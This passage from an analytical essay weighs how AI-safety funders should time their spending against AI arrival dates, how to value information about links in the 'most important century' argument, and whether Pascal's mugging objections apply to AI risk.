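A person who wants to help also has to decide when. MacAskill calculates that money invested for 200 years would grow 17,000-fold, which makes waiting attractive. If the return were one percentage point higher than the growth of the world economy, the money's share of the economy would grow sevenfold. A funder who cares about the next billion years would also lose very little of that future by waiting two centuries.

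That argument fails if the best opportunities disappear when transformative AI arrives. Suppose investments grow 5% a year, and there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives by 2060, after which the money would be useless for this purpose. A dollar invested in 2026 would grow to $5.25 by 2060, but its expected value is $2.63 because there is only an even chance that it could still be used. If the even chance comes in 2032 instead, the dollar grows to only $1.34 and its expected value is 67 cents. Money takes about 14 years to double at 5%, so investing beats spending only if the even chance comes after about 2040.

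If transformative AI is delayed by ten years, Karnofsky's probability that it arrives by 2100 falls by only 4 percentage points. But if a donor expects it around 2035, the same delay could reverse her decision about whether to spend or invest. The arrival date therefore matters much more for timing a donation than for judging whether this is the most important century.

MacAskill also considers whether later people will have better options. Suppose the best use of a unit of resources today does 1 unit of good, and a later person has an even chance of an option worth 2 and an even chance of one worth 0.5. Passing the resources on is then worth 1.25 units. But if there is a 30% chance that the later person is too late, that falls to 0.875, which is less than using them today. By 2025 he had told 80,000 Hours that he had "really changed" his view of when AI might arrive, and that he took seriously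 the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years.

Funders can spend some of their money each year and save the rest. Spending too much in one year is wasteful because there are only so many good projects and people. Cook and Corlouer calculated the best yearly spending rate for a single funder controlling all the money set aside for AI safety. If the problem is of medium difficulty, the funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year if the median date for AGI is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. If the problem is hard, the rate is 35% for 2030 but below 10% for the later dates, probably because the funder then has time to reach the steep part of the S-curve by saving.

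Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending at most 3% a year at the time. They estimated that the best schedule would usually do only 5% to 15% better than spending just each year's investment returns, so moderate errors in timing would not be disastrous. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model, in which the best spending rate is no more than 5% a year even if AGI is likely to arrive soon, though its author says the model is not correct. The two models disagree about how fast to spend, but both support spending faster when timelines are shorter.

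These calculations leave out some arguments for spending early. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) points out that new organisations need years to gain credibility, so money that arrives just before AGI may be hard to use. It concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) argues that many Anthropic employees may soon become rich and give to the same causes, which would make each dollar donated later less valuable. But keeping some savings could be very useful if people get clear warning that AGI is close. In Cook and Corlouer's model, being able to spend 10% of the money during a six-month warning period improves the result by 36%.

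### Which link to study next

The value of information is how much better a person expects to do by learning it before deciding than by deciding without it. If nothing she could learn would change her decision, the information has no value for that decision, however uncertain she is. She should therefore study the link in the argument whose plausible range of probabilities includes a point where her best choice changes, even if other links are more uncertain.

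Suppose a project costs $3 million and does $10 million of good if the first sense of the claim is true, so it breaks even at 30%. The probability of the first sense, estimated from the link between transformative AI and the end of human control, was 24% with one estimate of explosive growth and 41% with another. If the two are equally likely to be right, the average is 32.5%, and funding the project gains an expected $250,000. If the funder could learn which was right before deciding, she would fund the project only at 41%, where it gains $1.1 million. She has an even chance of learning that, so her expected gain would be $550,000, and she should be willing to pay up to the $300,000 difference for the answer.

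Research on lock-in would be worth nothing to her, even if she thought that a stable galactic civilization was either 99% or 1% likely to be achievable, because the first sense does not depend on lock-in. For a project that is worthwhile only in the second sense, the same research could be decisive. It would move the probability either to 33%, which is above the break-even points of both $1 million projects, or to 0.3%, which is below them.

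The most useful question may also be one that Karnofsky's three steps don't cover, such as how hard it is to make AI safe. In MacAskill's example, better information raises the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 80%. If a correct choice is worth 1 unit and a wrong one nothing, the information is worth 0.2 units. If a wrong choice instead does 1 unit of harm, the expected value rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so the information is worth 0.4 units, twice as much. Learning how hard AI is to make safe could therefore be worth more than a better estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, because it would help people choose between actions that may be harmful.

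### When the probabilities are tiny

In principle, a large enough gain can justify any sacrifice, however unlikely the gain is. By this reasoning, a stranger could persuade you to hand over your wallet by promising a large enough reward, even if you almost certainly wouldn't receive it. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and many people think it shows that tiny probabilities of vast rewards should not control decisions. MacAskill says that nobody has a good theory of how to value such small chances of vast rewards.

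The usual reply is that the probabilities in dispute here are not tiny. Karnofsky's minimum is 17%, and MacAskill, arguing against the claim, still gave a 0.1% to 1% chance that we live at the most influential time. Even someone who ignored every chance below one in a million would have to take both seriously. The probability is tiny only for someone who starts from a prior such as 1 in 10 million and thinks the evidence hardly changes it.

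This reply answers the objection for a government or a large funder that could substantially change the outcome, but not necessarily for one person. If her work has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the outcome when the second sense is true, and no chance otherwise, her overall chance of making a difference is about 1 in 6 million. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* argues that an individual's chances are still high enough, because most readers are only a few acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies.

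A commenter on the post adds that many small contributions can add up to a large one. If 100,000 people each improved the chance of a good outcome by one in a million, the total improvement would be 10 percentage points. If they all followed a rule of ignoring chances that small, none of that improvement would happen.

Estimates of small effects are also easy to inflate. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* notes that speculative projects predictably do less good than their best estimates suggest. Suppose ten projects would each do $1 million of good, but the estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of two. The project that looks best may appear to do nearly $2 million of good, so a funder who chooses it will usually get less than expected. The estimate for a speculative project should therefore be well above break-even before anyone funds it. The post still calls it silly to dismiss all work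 on existential risk because some people defend it with probabilities like 1 in a sextillion.

Small contributions also add up only if they don't all depend on the same unlikely assumption. If 100,000 people follow one theory of how to make AI safe, and that theory has a one in a million chance of being right, their combined chance of success is still no more than one in a million.
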